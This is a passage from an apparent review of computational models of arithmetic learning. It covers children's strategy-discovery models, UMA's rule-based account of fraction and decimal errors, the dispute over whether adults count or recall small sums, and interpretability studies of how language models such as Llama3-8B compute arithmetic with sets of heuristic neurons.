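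The model also reaches min by a different route from SCADS. On 13% of trials it recalled the larger number and then continued with the sum strategy. On these trials it learns to start with the larger number, so it can reach min without the intermediate step of counting on from the first number given, which HPM needed and children seldom take. No one has reported this mixed strategy in children. Hansen and colleagues suggest that observers may have recorded it as sum, which is possible because the definition of sum did not require a child to count her fingers as she raised them.

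### What the model still takes for granted

The comparison of error rates favors the model because its sums never go above 5, while the children also met larger ones. For the same reason, the model cannot attempt challenge problems such as 2 + 23, so it cannot reproduce the jump in the children's use of the min strategy that followed them.

The model also has a separate table for each problem, so what it learns about the order of steps on 2 + 3 has no effect on 3 + 2. It has to discover min anew for each problem, and a run of 210 trials on ten problems gives it only about 21 trials on each. Children extend new strategies to other problems slowly, but they do extend them. In the model, only learning from the give-a-number tasks carries over, so practice in giving 3 helps with every problem that contains a 3.

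The starting policy may also contain information about when to stop counting. Hansen and colleagues say that a child using shortcut-sum stops when the number she has reached feels right. In the model's table for 2 + 3, the sum strategy ends with five fingers up and the word "five", and the modellers have already made giving the answer the preferred action in that state. When the model counts on from 2, it reaches the same state and stops correctly. The starting policy has, in effect, given it the right stopping point for each of its ten problems. In SCADS, by contrast, a child stops because she has kept track of the second number. A problem whose answer she has never met would help to distinguish these accounts, because she could keep track of the second number but would have no answer to recognise.

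Even so, the origin of the supplied parts is easier to explain than the origin of the filter. Children learn to count and to give a number before they learn to add, and researchers can test whether a particular child has learned these skills. But the modellers still chose the strength of the counting habit.

A network could learn the habit instead, and Hansen and colleagues were already exploring a neural network that would share learning across problems. Rahman and Shrager later built a small network that practices counting first and can start addition at different points. Early in training, its likely answers to 3 + 4 include 5, the next number after 4. If addition starts too soon, the network counts too poorly for finger-counting to help, though further training soon corrects this. Once it counts well, it uses finger-counting more, then stops as it learns the sums. Finger-counting is its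 only backup strategy, and Rahman and Shrager have not yet added a way for it to discover new ones.

### Learning from the teacher's example

Giles and colleagues remove the filter in another way. Their model treats each strategy as a short program made from a few operations, such as counting, comparing two numbers and choosing between two courses of action. It then uses Bayes' rule to decide which programs are most credible:

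credibility of a strategy ∝ simplicity × performance

Simpler programs start with higher credibility, and programs gain more by answering quickly and accurately. Faulty programs lose credibility because their answers are wrong, so the model needs feedback but no separate knowledge of what makes a strategy legal.

The first version of the model in *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* (2026) failed because it skipped sum and shortcut-sum. It began by counting on from the first number, the simplest program that works, and then moved to min. The researchers next added a teaching phase, in which the model favours strategies whose answers and solution times match those of a teacher using sum. When it starts practising independently, the model moves to shortcut-sum, which is simpler and faster than sum but still fits the teacher's example reasonably well.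 Later it moves to counting on from the first number, and finally to min. The researchers report the same order whether the pressure is for speed or for accuracy.

This is a plausible explanation of why children start with the slow sum strategy and leave it in small steps. But the model regularly goes through a stage of counting on from the first number, which most children in Siegler and Jenkins's study skipped. Its built-in comparison operation also gives it an important part of the min strategy in advance. And it imitates only a teacher's answers and how long they take, whereas a child watching the teacher also sees her fingers and hears her count.

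### Whole strategies or smaller steps

Hansen and colleagues' model stores preferences for single actions rather than the strategies sum, shortcut-sum and min. An observer can identify these strategies only by looking back over a sequence of actions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that children, too, may often assemble a strategy from smaller steps while solving the problem instead of choosing it whole at the start.

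Siegler and Araya had already needed only two strategies in SCADS*, full calculation and the shortcut, to account for the five that Siegler and Stern had recorded on problems like 18 + 5 − 5. The other three were what an observer sees when the shortcut interrupts the calculation at different moments. Jones and VanLehn's GIPS also moved between named strategies by changing when a single step could end.

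If children work this way, a list of whole strategies describes what they do but not what they have learned. Hansen and colleagues had to sort their model's action sequences into the familiar strategies before they could compare it with children, and they left out any pattern that never made up more than 5% of trials. But a theory that starts from the list would misidentify what children learned. ASCM, for example, credits a fast, correct answer to the min strategy as a whole, when the child may have learned only that she can put up four fingers without counting them.

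Some evidence supports whole strategies, since children who seemed aware of discovering min went on to use it far more. A child might well assemble min from steps at first and later choose it as a unit.

Practice on a single step could help distinguish the two models. In Hansen and colleagues' model, every problem that contains a 4 uses the same skill of giving 4. A child who spent a week showing four fingers at once, without doing any addition, should therefore start using min on 4 + 1 sooner than on 3 + 1. ASCM keeps its records for whole strategies, so the same practice should make no difference.

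## Up to 2026: one model for all of arithmetic, and the dispute over adult counting

Most of the models so far add small whole numbers, and those that discover strategies stop once they reach min. Children then spend years on multiplication, fractions and decimals, where many adopt procedures that give wrong answers, something Siegler and Jenkins's preschoolers never did. Braithwaite and Siegler's *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals* covers this period, from first to sixth grade, with one program called UMA (Unified Model of Arithmetic).

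### Rules with a piece missing

UMA is a production system in the style of ACT-R. Its correct rules carry out common procedures, such as column addition or multiplying fractions top by top and bottom by bottom. It starts at first grade, so it can already add by counting on.

Braithwaite and Siegler also wrote faulty rules, which they call mal-rules, by deleting parts of correct ones. Deleting part of a rule's condition produces overgeneralisation, because the rule can then apply to problems it does not suit. Deleting part of its action produces omission, where the rule skips a step.

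| Error | What the faulty rule lacks |
|---|---|
| 3/5 + 1/4 = 4/9 | The condition that limits "work on tops and bottoms separately" to multiplication |
| 4/5 × 3/5 = 12/5 | The condition that limits "keep the common denominator" to addition and subtraction |
| 2.4 × 1.2 = 28.8 | The condition that limits "bring the decimal point straight down" to addition and subtraction |
| 3/5 ÷ 1/4 = 3/20 | The step that turns the second fraction upside down |
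| 5 + 3 = 7 | One increase in the running total, although the count of steps moved on |

A faulty rule can persist because it often gives the right answer. The overgeneralised addition rule works on addition problems, and each correct answer strengthens it. UMA stores a weight for each rule paired with each feature of a problem, such as the operation, the type of numbers and whether two fractions have equal denominators. A rule's activation, A, is the average of its weights for the features present. When several rules apply, UMA uses the same selection equation as ACT-R, with gA in place of V/t. The decision determinism parameter, g, sets how closely UMA's choices follow the activations. When g is zero, UMA picks at random.

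After each practice problem, UMA adjusts the weights of all the rules it used. A right answer adds 1 and a wrong answer adds 0.5 − d, where d is a parameter called error discount. A mistake lowers the weights by 0.4 when d is 0.9 but raises them by 0.4 when d is 0.1, so a simulated student can become more likely to repeat a procedure that has just failed.

The weights in this example are invented. On 3/5 × 1/5, the multiplication rule has a weight of 90 for "multiplication", 54 for "two fractions" and 6 for "equal denominators", so its activation is 50. The overgeneralised addition rule has weights of 0, 40 and 50 for the same features, mainly because it gave correct answers to addition problems, so its activation is 30. If these are the only candidates, UMA multiplies correctly 88% of the time with g at 0.10 but only 55% with g at 0.01. On 3/5 × 1/4, the multiplication rule might have a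 weight of 90 for "unequal denominators", because it has been used more often on such problems. If the addition rule's weights stay the same, the figures rise to 99% and 62%.

UMA also has a memory for the sums and products of numbers up to 10, with a random retrieval threshold like the confidence criterion in Siegler and Shrager's program.

### Six years of textbook problems

Braithwaite and Siegler trained UMA on 3,222 problems from an American textbook series, in textbook order, and tested it after each grade. By sixth grade it correctly answered 98.3% of single-digit additions and 94.2% of multiplications. Its five most common errors on 6 × 9 were 45, 36, 72, 63 and 48, all of which children also gave.

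Fractions and decimals are a harder test, because children make many more errors on them. UMA answered 52.6% of the fraction problems correctly, and children answered 51.6%. On decimals, UMA answered 73.8% correctly and children 64.3%. UMA produced the children's most common error on every problem. When children got a fraction problem wrong, 72% of the time they gave an answer that UMA also gave at some point. For decimals, the figure was 61%. The frequencies of specific wrong answers from UMA and from children correlated at 0.83 for fractions and 0.88 for decimals. Deleting parts of correct rules therefore explains most of the children's errors but leaves a substantial minority unexplained.

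The most persuasive results concern the amount of practice. Children make more mistakes multiplying fractions with equal denominators than with unequal ones, even though the procedure is the same. UMA shows the same difference, with 54.7% correct for equal denominators and 66.0% for unequal ones. Its textbooks contained 145 fraction multiplications with unequal denominators and only 6 with equal ones. If practice explains the difference, a child who practiced a different mix of problems should show a different pattern, which makes the explanation easy to test.

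Difficulty depends on more than practice. The textbooks had 185 decimal multiplication problems and only 66 decimal addition problems, but UMA, like children, did better on addition (83.0%, against 64.6% for multiplication). Multiplying decimals has more steps where a rule can go wrong.

A rule can give the right answer on a problem it isn't meant for. For example, dividing the numerators and denominators separately turns 3/5 ÷ 1/5 into the correct answer, 3/1. UMA was correct on 41.6% of trials with this problem, compared with 16.3% for 4/5 ÷ 3/5, where dividing 4 by 3 does not give a whole number. For children, the figures were 35.8% and 20.0%.

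### A thousand students from four settings

Children of the same age, with the same textbooks, use different mixes of strategies. Braithwaite and Siegler propose that they have access to the same procedures but differ in a few parameters that govern how they learn and decide. To test this, they created 1,000 simulated students, one for each combination of these settings:

- *Decision determinism (g):* ten values from 0.01 to 0.10.
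- *Error discount (d):* five values from 0.1 to 0.9.
- *Average retrieval threshold:* four values from 3 to 6.
- *Initial counting experience:* five values from 0 to 100, which set how strongly the student prefers the correct counting rule at the start of first grade.

Each student kept the same settings for all six years. The researchers chose ranges for these settings that gave reasonable results in early tests, and did not fit the ranges to the children's data.

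They first looked for the three types of first grader that Siegler described in 1988: good students, not-so-good students, and perfectionists, who are accurate but often count. They grouped the simulated students by whether their accuracy and their use of retrieval were each above or below average.

| First-grade addition | Share of simulated students | Mean g | Mean threshold | Mean initial counting experience |
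|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, more retrieval (good students) | 67% | 0.065 | 4.4 | 61 |
| Less accurate, less retrieval (not-so-good students) | 20% | 0.023 | 4.4 | 28 |
| Accurate, less retrieval (perfectionists) | 12% | 0.054 | 5.5 | 27 |
| Less accurate, more retrieval | 1% | 0.020 | 3.0 | 50 |

Dividing students on two measures gives four possible groups, so finding three of them is not impressive by itself. The nearly empty fourth group, which combines frequent recall with poor accuracy, is more informative. In UMA, as in Siegler and Shrager's program, this combination is rare because poor counting delays recall. Siegler did not report such a group either.

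The parameters also suggest a second explanation of perfectionism. The simulated perfectionists had the expected high threshold, but they also began with little counting experience. A cautious child and a child who started counting late could therefore look alike in first grade, although a teacher might want to treat them differently.

For fractions and decimals, the researchers classified each student by the procedures they used across the whole test. "Perseveration" means using one operation's procedure on most problems, regardless of the operation sign.

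| Profile | Fractions: children | Fractions: UMA | Decimals: children | Decimals: UMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct strategies | 31% | 15% | 47% | 69% |
| Addition/subtraction perseveration | 25% | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Multiplication perseveration | 12% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Variable strategies | 22% | 61% | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 10% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

All four profiles appear in UMA, and two parameters largely separate them. Students with variable strategies had a low g, averaging 0.042 for fractions and 0.030 for decimals, because they often ignore what practice has taught them. Students who stuck to the addition procedure had a high g (0.081 for fractions and 0.071 for decimals) and a lower d (0.42 and 0.29). They learn that procedure first, follow their strongest rule closely, and do not weaken it enough when it fails. Students with mostly correct strategies had a fairly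 high g and a d of 0.69 for fractions and 0.55 for decimals. The retrieval threshold and counting experience made little difference to which profile a student showed.

The explanation of multiplication perseveration is less secure. Simulated students who showed it on fractions had a high average g and a very low average d (0.079 and 0.18), but those who showed it on decimals had a low g and a moderate d (0.032 and 0.54). The decimal group had only about ten simulated students, so its averages may be unreliable.

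The simulated shares fit the children's poorly, especially for fractions, where 61% of simulated students had variable strategies, compared with 22% of children. The cause may be the makeup of the simulated class more than the learning rule, because the researchers spread g evenly over its ten values and nothing suggests that children are spread the same way. They note that an earlier version of the model, with different parameter values, came closer. The simulation shows that differences in a few parameters are enough to produce the profiles. Showing that these differences cause the profiles in children would require estimating a child's parameters from one set of problems and then predicting her strategies on another.

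Braithwaite and Siegler took a step towards this by comparing skills across grades. Among the simulated students, accuracy in first-grade addition explained 28% of the variance in sixth-grade fraction arithmetic. With the four parameters controlled, addition uniquely explained only 4%. Children's early skills also predict later ones, and the relation weakens when researchers control for general abilities. But in a study that Braithwaite and Siegler cite, third-grade addition explained only 9% of the variance in fraction arithmetic a year later. Real children probably change more than simulated students, whose parameters never vary, and tests measure them less precisely.

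UMA derives how often students use each procedure and how this changes, but the modellers supplied the procedures themselves. They wrote every faulty rule by hand, chose which features of a problem matter, and kept most procedures unavailable until the textbook reached them. They limited which faulty rules they could write by allowing only deletions, and a handful of these rules determines wrong answers to any number of new problems. Decimal arithmetic needed just four. But children do not make every possible deletion. When adding fractions, for example, they may forget to convert the numerators but seldom forget to convert the denominators, which would defeat the purpose of converting. To explain this, Braithwaite and Siegler suggest a constraint like SCADS's goal sketch, which would again raise the question of where children get such a constraint.

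The meaning of g is also uncertain. Braithwaite and Siegler point out that multiplying the activations by g when choosing is almost mathematically equivalent to multiplying every weight change by g when learning. A child who chooses haphazardly would therefore give nearly the same answers as a child who learns little from each problem. Researchers who study adults have a similar problem with solution times.

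### Racing, choosing or counting faster

Like most earlier models, UMA assumes that practice moves people from counting to recall. Psychologists disagree about how this happens, and some doubt that it happens at all for small sums.

In Gordon Logan's instance theory of 1988, a person stores a separate trace each time she solves a problem. When she meets the problem again, its traces race against the counting procedure, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Neither counting nor any single trace gets faster. Recall takes over because more traces make it more likely that one will finish early. Suppose that each trace has a 10% chance of finishing before a short count. Memory then wins 10% of the time with one trace, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. If each trace has a 30% chance against a longer count, memory wins 97% of the time with ten traces. People should therefore move to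 recall sooner on problems that need more counting.

*Bending the Power Law* (Rickard, 1997) argues instead that a person selects either the procedure or recall at the start of each trial, because she can complete only one retrieval at a time. Recall competes only with the first step of the procedure, so the number of later steps does not affect when she switches to recall.

The two theories predict different learning curves. In many skills, the time T falls with the number of practice trials N according to a "power law":

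T = a + bN⁻ᶜ

Here a is the fastest possible time, b is the most time practice can save, and c determines how quickly it saves that time. If a is negligible, plotting log T against log N gives a straight line. Instance theory predicts a power law for the overall times, whereas Rickard predicts one for each strategy but not for the average of both. If counting takes 4 seconds, recall takes 1.5 and the share of recall rises from 10% to 90%, the average drops from 3.75 seconds to 1.75 even if neither strategy gets faster. This drop puts a bend in the logarithmic plot of the average times.

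To test this, Rickard invented "pound arithmetic". To solve 4 # 17, a person subtracts 4 from 17, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to 17 to get 31. Eighteen students practised 12 problems 90 times each and reported their strategy on a third of the trials. By about the sixtieth repetition they were recalling nearly every answer. For 41% of the problems the change was abrupt, with no return to the procedure. Overall times bent away from the straight line, but times for each strategy did not. Another student, who kept to the procedure throughout, was among the fastest at the beginning and the slowest at the end, and his times followed a power law without a bend.

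Both theories explained 94% of the variance, so a single measure of fit could not have settled the matter. The evidence came from where the predictions were wrong. But there is also some evidence for a race. Rickard cites an experiment by Compton and Logan in which people said they had counted and remembered at the same time on 24% of problems, and their times on those problems were between the times for counting and for remembering.

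Catherine Thevenot and Pierre Barrouillet question this change. They propose that adults still count to solve very small sums, but so quickly that they notice only the answer and believe they remembered it. *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (Chen and Campbell, 2017) describes a version of this theory and then criticises it. In this version, an adult solving 3 + 2 represents the 3 as three items in working memory and matches them one by one to 1, 2 and 3 on a mental number line. The adult then represents the 2 as two items and moves on to 4 and 5. Each step takes a few hundredths of a second. The procedure works only for numbers up to four, because attention cannot hold more items at once.

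### Evidence from adding numbers to letters

Researchers cannot easily watch an adult learn 3 + 2, so they use alphabet arithmetic, in which C + 3 = F because F is three letters after C. Adults begin this task by counting through the alphabet. The size of the number should affect their response time much less if they recall the answer than if they count, because each extra letter should add to the time spent counting.

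Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, review the main results. Logan and Klapp trained adults for 12 days with the numbers 2 to 5. At first, each extra letter added 486 milliseconds to the response time. By the end, it added only 45, which was not statistically significant. Logan and Klapp took this as evidence of a change from counting to recall.

Thevenot and colleagues later noticed that people in such experiments answer problems with the largest number unusually fast. When the researchers left these problems out, answer times after training still rose with the size of the number. Only 6 of 19 people in one experiment and 7 of 21 in another were unusually fast on the largest number. The flat average seems to combine times from a majority who were still counting and a minority who had memorised the problems with the largest number.

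Another supposed sign of counting is in doubt. In 1999, Jane Zbrodoff argued that a person who is counting to check A + 5 = E can stop as soon as she reaches E, so she should reject it faster than A + 5 = G. This difference disappeared with training, apparently because people had stopped counting. Dewi and colleagues point out that even at the start of training, people were no faster to reject answers one letter too low than to accept correct ones. People may have rejected other wrong answers without counting. For example, G + 3 = H is obviously false to anyone who knows that H comes straight after G. When Dewi and colleagues trained 19 adults themselves, they did not find the early-stopping effect.

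Adults have recited the alphabet since childhood, which is a drawback of using it in these experiments. In *A Computational Model of Counting along a Mental Line*, Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues (2021) therefore had 19 students learn an arbitrary sequence that began X, G, R, Q, D, F. Over 15 sessions, the extra time for each step fell from 760 milliseconds to 82 milliseconds but remained statistically significant. From the fifth session, problems with 5 took no longer than problems with 4, which again suggests some memorising of the longest problems.

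Rickard's own experiment with letters suggests that people recall the answers instead of counting. His 21 participants used the numbers 3, 5 and 7. They reported recall on about 79% of trials for each number, and the number had no detectable effect on how long recall took. The reports alone don't rule out hidden counting, since people who count without noticing would also report recall. But hidden counting would not easily explain the similar times, because seven steps should take longer than three. The two studies' results may differ because Rickard's material was easier to memorise. He used 24 fixed equations, while Chouteau and colleagues used 32 problems, each with right and wrong answers.

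### The reply from defenders of retrieval

Barrouillet and Thevenot found that, in ordinary addition, adults take about 20 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the sum when the two numbers are different and no larger than 4. In a later experiment with 90 adults, a similar effect appeared among people who said they always remembered these answers, but not for sums from 7 to 10 with one number larger than 4. The researchers concluded that people count only when neither number is larger than 4.

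Chen and Campbell reanalysed these results and found several problems:

- People solved 4 + 1 and 1 + 4 in 795 milliseconds on average but took 843 for 3 + 2 and 2 + 3. If they counted out both numbers, the times should be equal.
- With problems containing a 1 set aside, times rose in an almost perfectly straight line from sums of 5 to sums of 8. This line crosses the supposed boundary between counting and recall.
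- The researchers asked about strategies only after people had already practised each problem six times. Some earlier answers may have come from slow, deliberate counting that had since given way to recall.

They also showed that a model with no counting can produce the same curve. In Campbell's network interference model, similar facts compete when a person tries to recall one of them, and the competition is stronger for larger answers because large numbers seem closer together. The model's predictions correlated at 0.964 with the times for the 12 very small problems, but it did not reproduce the overall advantage for problems containing a 1.

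Their best argument comes from transfer between problems. If people use a procedure for 4 + 3, practising it should make them faster at 3 + 2, which uses some of the same steps. Campbell and his colleagues repeatedly found no such benefit for ordinary sums without a zero. They did find it for adding zero, which people do by a rule, and for alphabet arithmetic, which people do by counting. Adults also got faster at problems such as 4 + 1 when they repeated them, so the lack of transfer doesn't mean they had no room to improve.

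This is strong evidence against shared counting steps in adults' everyday addition. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people still count through letters after a few weeks of practice, because that claim predicts transfer. Each side may be right about the task that best supports its view.

### Letting counting improve while memory grows

AutoCoP, the program that Chouteau and colleagues built, tests how much faster counting can explain without any recall. To check X + 3 = Q, it moves from X to G, R and Q, while keeping the problem and its count in working memory. Items in working memory fade, and refreshing them adds time. The time for each move depends on how often the program has made that move before:

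time in milliseconds = 20 + 740e^(−moves/72)

The model takes 760 milliseconds to make a move the first time, 292 after 72 repetitions, and 57 after 216. A problem benefits from practice on any other problem that crosses the same part of the sequence. Chouteau and colleagues estimated the constants behind these times, 740 and 72, from their experiment and reported an average error of 274 milliseconds, or 12% of the average solution time. Because this version never recalls an answer, it cannot produce the special advantage of the longest problems.

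*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), published in *Cognitive Science* in April, combines faster counting with memory. With practice, the model strengthens the link between a problem and its answer, and its counting also speeds up along the sequence. For each problem, it chooses between counting and recall based on the expected time for each.

An invented example shows why this rule can produce a lasting mixture. Suppose recall takes 1.2 seconds and each counting step takes 0.3. The model solves A + 2 by counting, which takes 0.6 seconds, but recalls the answer to A + 5, because counting would take 1.5. If practice cuts each step to 0.15 seconds before recall improves, counting becomes faster than recall on both problems. The final mix depends on which process improves faster, and this can differ from problem to problem.

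The first simulation used data from adults who practised alphabet arithmetic for three weeks. The model reproduced their tendency to memorise larger problems before smaller ones, the opposite of what usually happens with children's sums. The finding also fits Logan's race model, but not Rickard's claim that the length of the procedure makes no difference.

The second simulation is a better test of the counting mechanism. One group of people trained on neighbouring starting letters (A, B, C) and another on letters with gaps (A, C, E). The second group relied more on recall, and so did the model.

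An example with three starting letters and the numbers 2 to 5 shows why. Counting through all 12 problems takes 42 moves in either group. With A, B and C, people make only seven different moves, from A to B up to G to H, so they practise each one six times on average. With A, C and E, they make nine different moves and practise each one fewer than five times on average, so this group's counting speeds up more slowly and recall has an advantage for longer.

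*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* concludes that neither counting nor recall dominates at the end of learning. People continue to use both, depending on the size of the problem and how the problems relate to one another. The model derives this mixture from two learning processes, but counting and recall are themselves built into it.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

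A small effect of number size can come from different processes. Adults in an early study took about 20 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the smaller number. They may have been counting quickly. But if they recalled the answer on 95% of trials and otherwise counted at a six-year-old's speed of 400 milliseconds a step, the average would also rise by 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds. Interference in memory can produce a similar rise without any counting. A better fit to the average times would not show which explanation is right.

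The theories differ more clearly on other measurements. The table gives the predictions that follow from the simplest version of each.

| Measurement | Logan's race | Rickard's selection | Automatic counting | The 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do people begin to recall longer problems? | Sooner than short ones | At the same time as short ones | They keep counting | Sooner than short ones |
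| Does practising C + 3 make B + 4 faster? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if they still count on B + 4 |
| What happens if the starting letters have gaps between them? | No change | No change | Counting speeds up more slowly | People recall more answers |

Researchers also need to look at each person and each problem separately, since averages can hide both the abrupt changes that Rickard found and the minority who memorise the longest problems. People's reports of their strategies help identify slow, deliberate counting but cannot rule out counting they do not notice. Experiments can avoid relying on these reports by using transfer or the spacing of the starting letters to vary how much practice the counting steps get.

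No model yet covers both schoolchildren's errors and trained adults' solution times. UMA predicts answers and strategies but not solution times, and practice makes its counting more reliable but not faster. Université Grenoble Alpes' *MA+3* (2025) describes a project to adapt UMA to alphabet arithmetic and test it on data from adults. The practical aim is to learn whether teachers should have children practise fast counting or memorise the answers.

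## From 2024: a language model's arithmetic heuristics and how networks learn arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It learns arithmetic from the sums in its training text, so researchers have to examine the model after training to find out how it adds. They began by listing its heuristics.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each recognise one pattern in the numbers. Later researchers have mostly built on the paper's list of these heuristics. Most of its detailed results come from Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

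### How many neurons produce one answer

Llama3-8B divides text into tokens, and every whole number below 1,000 is a single token. The prompt "226-68=" therefore has four tokens, and the model has to produce "158" in one step rather than digit by digit. It computes the answer mainly with attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Each neuron produces one number, called an activation, from the information at a single position.

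To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on "226-68=" but replaced one part's output with its output on another problem, such as "21+17=". If this moved probability from 158 towards 38, the part mattered. The model turned out to work roughly like this:

1. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, at the equals sign.
2. From about the middle layer onwards, neurons at that position respond to patterns in the numbers.
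3. Each neuron raises the scores of some possible answers, in proportion to its activation.
4. The model converts the total scores into probabilities, with the same equation that ACT-R uses to select between competing facts.

For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtraction problems whose results lie between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It cannot pick out 158 by itself, but other neurons respond to other patterns. In this simplified example, one neuron of each kind adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits its pattern:

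| Pattern in the result | 158 | 168 | 152 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No other number below 1,000 fits all three patterns. With one neuron of each kind, 158 has the highest score but a probability of only 1%, because the rest is spread across 999 other answers. With five neurons of each kind, its probability is 76%, and with ten it is 99.8%. Many small contributions can therefore bring the probability of one answer close to 100%, even though each neuron's pattern also fits other answers.

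The real model also has neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers, for example by activating when the first is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the model's answers largely intact.

A bag of heuristics differs from a child's repertoire of strategies because the neurons for 226 − 68 all act together. These neurons are more like the small steps in Hansen and colleagues' model than like the sum and min strategies.

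### Matching neurons to patterns

Nikankin and colleagues looked at plots of when each neuron was active and drew up five types of pattern by hand:

- *Range:* one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- *Remainder:* one of them leaves a certain remainder when divided by a small number.
- *Digits:* one of them has particular digits, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
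- *Equal numbers:* the two numbers are the same, as in 68 − 68.
- *Several results:* the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers. This type applies only to division.

A program then compared every important neuron with every version of these patterns. If 1,000 problems fit a pattern, the program took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many of them fit the pattern. If at least 60% did, the neuron matched the pattern. For neurons that directly raise the scores of answers, the program also considered how much the neuron raised the score of the right answer on each problem.

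By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The remainder type alone has 83 versions, and each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. Some patterns are also much easier to match by chance than others. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with that pattern by about 50%. Only about 9% of the subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a 60% overlap with that pattern is much stronger evidence.

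Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by patterns people can recognise. They couldn't clearly identify a pattern in the other 9% of neurons, although these neurons also affected the answers.

### Switching the neurons off

The researchers got better evidence that the heuristics matter by silencing every neuron that matched a particular heuristic, then testing the model on problems that fit the heuristic and problems that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than it fell on the others. It did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer and partly because a neuron often doesn't activate on some of the problems that fit its pattern.

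In another experiment, the researchers used a problem's numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply to it, then silenced the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy dropped much more than when they silenced the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The list of heuristics can therefore be used to predict which neurons a given problem depends on, which would be hard to explain if the labels were only convenient descriptions.

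But the list does not predict which problems the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail when too few heuristics applied to a problem. They compared 50 problems it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong, and found more matching neurons on average for the problems it got wrong. However, the neurons added slightly more in total to the right answer's score on the problems the model got right.

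So how strongly the neurons respond matters more than how many of them match, much as the strengths of the associations mattered in Siegler and Shrager's program. Explaining the model's errors requires knowing how strong each heuristic is as well as which heuristics the model uses, and we would still need to explain where those strengths come from.

### How the heuristics develop during training

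To see how the heuristics form, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from its training. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic reasonably well, to the final one at step 143,000.

The final heuristics developed gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, some neurons already matched the pattern they would match at the end, and their share grew as training continued. Other neurons matched a heuristic for a while and later lost it, but the heuristics that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint. Silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign that the model had first used another method for arithmetic and later replaced it with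 the heuristics.

This evidence has two important gaps. The study begins when the model can already do some arithmetic, so the model could have used and abandoned a different method before step 23,000. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. The researchers tested the effect of silencing neurons on problems that Pythia got right, and for subtraction those problems are a small and possibly unusual set.

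The study describes how the heuristics develop. It shows that a neuron came to match a pattern by a certain training step, but it does not explain why that pattern formed instead of another.

### Later work on the list

Researchers have since confirmed that these neurons matter, but they disagree about how best to describe them. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that language models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In the problem 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are separate, only the last digit should change, making the answer 573. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the expected answer on 51% of problems for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

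The main experiments used only problems without carrying. When the researchers swapped in units-digit activations from a problem that needed a carry, the last digit usually changed but the tens digit did not go up by one. The model therefore seems to handle carrying somewhere else.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are pieces of these digit groups. A neuron that responds to even results could belong to the units group, since the last digit determines whether a number is even. In a small exploratory check, they found such a neuron in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. But this cannot explain every heuristic neuron. One of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons responds to subtraction results divisible by 8, and no single digit determines that. For example, 192 is divisible by 8 but 182 is not.

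The two teams also selected their neurons differently. The digit groups include about 60% of a layer's neurons on average, while Nikankin and colleagues kept the 1.5% with the largest effect on the answer. The number of items listed depends partly on how the observer divides them, as with children's shortcut-sum and "shortcut-min".

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the same problem appears as a sum, a word problem or Python code. In three Llama models, they found a core set of neurons that mattered in all three forms. Silencing this set greatly damaged the models' arithmetic, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt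 into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication.

The corrections are weaker evidence than they look, because activations from when the model answers the same problem correctly already contain much of the answer. They show that the shared neurons can deliver the answer in either form, but not why the model originally failed.

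The labels are also less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms (53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations). Many of the rest matched overlapping sets of types, so their labels often differed only in part. Still, a label that changes when the same problem appears in words may describe only how the neuron behaves on one kind of input.

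Apart from the analysis of the Pythia checkpoints, all of this work examines models after training. None of the models is among the strongest systems of 2026.

### Why a network learns the highest digit first

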